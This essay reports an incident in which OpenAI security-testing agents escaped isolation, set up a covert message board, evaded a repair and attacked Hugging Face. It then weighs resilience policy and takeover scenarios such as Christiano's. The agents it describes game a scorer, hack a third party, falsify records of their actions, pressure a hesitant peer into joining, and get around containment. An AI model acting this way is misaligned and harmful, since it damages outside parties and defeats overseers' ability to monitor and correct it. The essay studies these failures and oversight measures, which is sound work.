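OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Many found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

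The two main accounts were both published on August 26. OpenAI gave its own in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on the days around the attack. It was written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

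| Date | Event, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the service to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashes the service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, but agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
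| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

#### Why didn't the agents stop?

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working.

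Agents had quickly found a way to produce the required answers by cheating. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 percent quickly joined it. OpenAI quotes a few that refused because they considered the activity unethical. Another agent paused for a similar reason, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agent that had paused had no more reason to accept the other's authority than a driver has to trust an untrained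 person directing traffic.

#### Warnings and late detection

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One team had seen agents exchanging messages on a message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the board or understand its significance. The Ohio grid operators in 2003 also received warnings, in their case by telephone, but didn't put them together in time.

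OpenAI has automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for, so the monitors might do worse against something new.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. That was how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

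#### Did the agents resist containment?

In its first repair, OpenAI closed a known security hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but the agents found new flaws and were back on the internet the day the rebuild was finished.

Whether this counts as resistance depends on how the word is defined. At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained some false entries. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. An engineer trying to contain them would still have had to deal with a repair that didn't hold and records that weren't entirely reliable.

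Stopping the tests was a cruder response, but it didn't require OpenAI to find every security flaw first. The company also quarantined the model that had driven most of the attack. It could do both without interrupting anything the public relied on, and it says customer data and services weren't affected. If hospitals or power stations had depended on these agents, shutting them down would have been a much harder decision.

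OpenAI has since told staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. As with a conflict monitor, the default is to stop. A 30-minute limit would probably have been fast enough in July, when the new message board took a few hours to attract its first 50 agents. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

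#### How good is the evidence?

OpenAI commissioned the independent review and limited it to July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three investigators, who took no payment, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand complete records of agents' work. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions.

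The May warnings and OpenAI's slow response were outside their remit, so those parts of the story come from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent them because they make it look worse.

The agents also had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT instructions and controls made similar attacks more than 100 times less likely. Although OpenAI ran these tests itself, the result is a good reason not to assume that publicly available agents carry out such attacks as often.

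### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. In a blackout, for example, a battery at a traffic signal is useful whether a storm, a software fault or a cyberattack cut the power, so the city doesn't have to predict the cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe and weighing costs against benefits. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but they say AI risk has no useful set of similar past events. By that reasoning, the record of blackouts can't provide a probability of AI catastrophe either.

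Many of the measures they favour should help whatever AI turns out to be like. These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also cautiously support making powerful AI widely available, partly because restricting it to a few companies creates single points of failure. They acknowledge that wide availability could make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control.

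The Hugging Face incident illustrates that trade-off. If many organisations have capable AI, a victim of an attack can use it for defence without depending on one provider. But OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and not everyone who runs them will monitor them.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) define resilience as society's capacity to keep repeating a three-step cycle in which it identifies a risk, looks for possible responses, then carries them out and measures whether they worked. They concede that this is especially hard with advanced AI because the technology changes quickly, its effects may be very large, and its use can lead to harm indirectly.

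The biggest problem may be that advanced AI could fail in new ways faster than people can adapt. Montgomery County was still adapting to the first failure of its traffic computer when the computer failed again almost eight months later. OpenAI's agents got around the company's repair within days. A society that needs two years to adapt to a new kind of failure can handle one every five years, but will fall behind if one appears every six months.

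In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) also argues for resilience, because damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Asking people to stay home, as New York did in 2003, wouldn't work against an ongoing problem.

Nobody yet knows how resilient any society is to AI failures. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring this. It takes its definition of resilience from disaster research, as the ability of communities to cope with "external stresses and disturbances". The word "external" doesn't fit AI failures very well, because people may also use AI to respond to them. If a city's emergency planners relied on the same model that had failed, they would lose a tool they needed for their response.

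#### Has the incident refuted the normal-technology view?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue a single goal over a long period are especially prone to misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers intended. They expected such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world settings.

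The July agents gained no points from the attack, but they broke into a real company's servers. OpenAI was slower to shut them down than the paper-clip robot's owners would have been. But the agents were in testing, and OpenAI did eventually stop them, pause some of its training and change its rules. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count that response as the kind of correction they expect, though it came after the harm.

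*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, disputes an earlier step in the argument. It argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, that doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. But it accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, so one can support resilience without thinking that AI failures will resemble power cuts.

### Could people lose the ability to recover?

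A good record of coping with outages wouldn't rule out the kind of failure that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines a society that hands more and more work to AI systems that nobody fully understands. Some of these systems seek influence because doing so helped them perform well in training, and they behave well only as long as that serves them.

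In this scenario, people notice small failures and fix them. Automation keeps spreading until society could no longer recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack exposes a few systems to conditions they weren't trained for. Their failures disturb other systems, which then fail too. This cascade resembles Ohio's, except that the failing systems may also act to keep their influence.

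Christiano's argument implies that past success is weak evidence that people would cope with failures of advanced AI. If people reliably fix small problems, their record looks good until a large one occurs that they can't fix. The North American grid followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Its operators routinely handled the loss of single lines before the August 2003 blackout, although the grid could still be repaired afterwards.

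Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a related conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) without assuming that any AI system seeks power. They argue that governments and economies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work instead, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This might happen without a distinct failure, so people would have no obvious moment to take over. Even if they still knew how to do the work by hand, they might lack the influence to insist on doing it.

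Both works are arguments about the future, and nobody has seen either process run to its end. The July incident supports one part of Christiano's account, because agents trained to score well took actions their developers hadn't intended. It doesn't show that the agents wanted lasting influence.

The incident may also count against another part of Christiano's argument, his worry that society might never get a medium-sized warning because it would keep fixing the small failures. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and responded by delaying some of its most important work. The warning is useful only if other companies also act on it.

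Narayanan and Kapoor would reply to both works that people remain in control of AI because organisations adopt it slowly and already have financial controls and safety rules for important decisions. This too is partly a prediction, since a company under pressure from a faster competitor could decide that a human check costs too much. They share some of Kulveit's concerns, and consider concentration of power and the weakening of democracy more pressing than an AI takeover.

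The disagreement is partly about whether people will correct failures early enough to remain able to correct later ones. A city could track this in its own services by recording how long staff can run each one without AI, and whether that time shrinks each year. Blackout records can't settle the question, because a power cut doesn't make a city less able to handle the next one the way ten years without practice might.

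### Which premises hold?

The verdicts on service outages rest partly on the trading studies, and the verdicts on unauthorised agents rest partly on the Hugging Face incident. The middle column is mostly inference from silent failures in traffic signals and power grids.

| Premise | An AI service becomes unavailable | A system makes bad decisions unnoticed | An agent acts outside its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
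| People notice | Holds: users get no answer | Fails: each decision looks normal | Partly holds: staff saw signs in May but didn't connect them |
| It stops or enters a safe state | Partly holds: stopping can leave an automated task half done | Fails: it keeps running | Fails: agents kept going on impossible tasks |
| A simple shared fallback exists | Partly holds: users can switch providers if the others have room | Partly holds: people could decide instead, but nobody tells them to | Partly holds: OpenAI could stop the tests, but outsiders had no agreed procedure |
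| People can do the work | Partly holds: only while they keep the skill | Partly holds: only with enough trained staff | Holds for the July tests, which no public service needed; uncertain for agents in essential services |
| It is limited in place and time | Partly holds: outages have lasted hours, but can affect users everywhere | Fails: shared software can spread a fault widely for months | Partly holds: it reached other companies, but ended within weeks |
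| It doesn't respond to containment | Holds: an unavailable service does nothing | Holds for ordinary faults; Christiano argues that it may not for more capable systems | Fails: agents got around the first repair |
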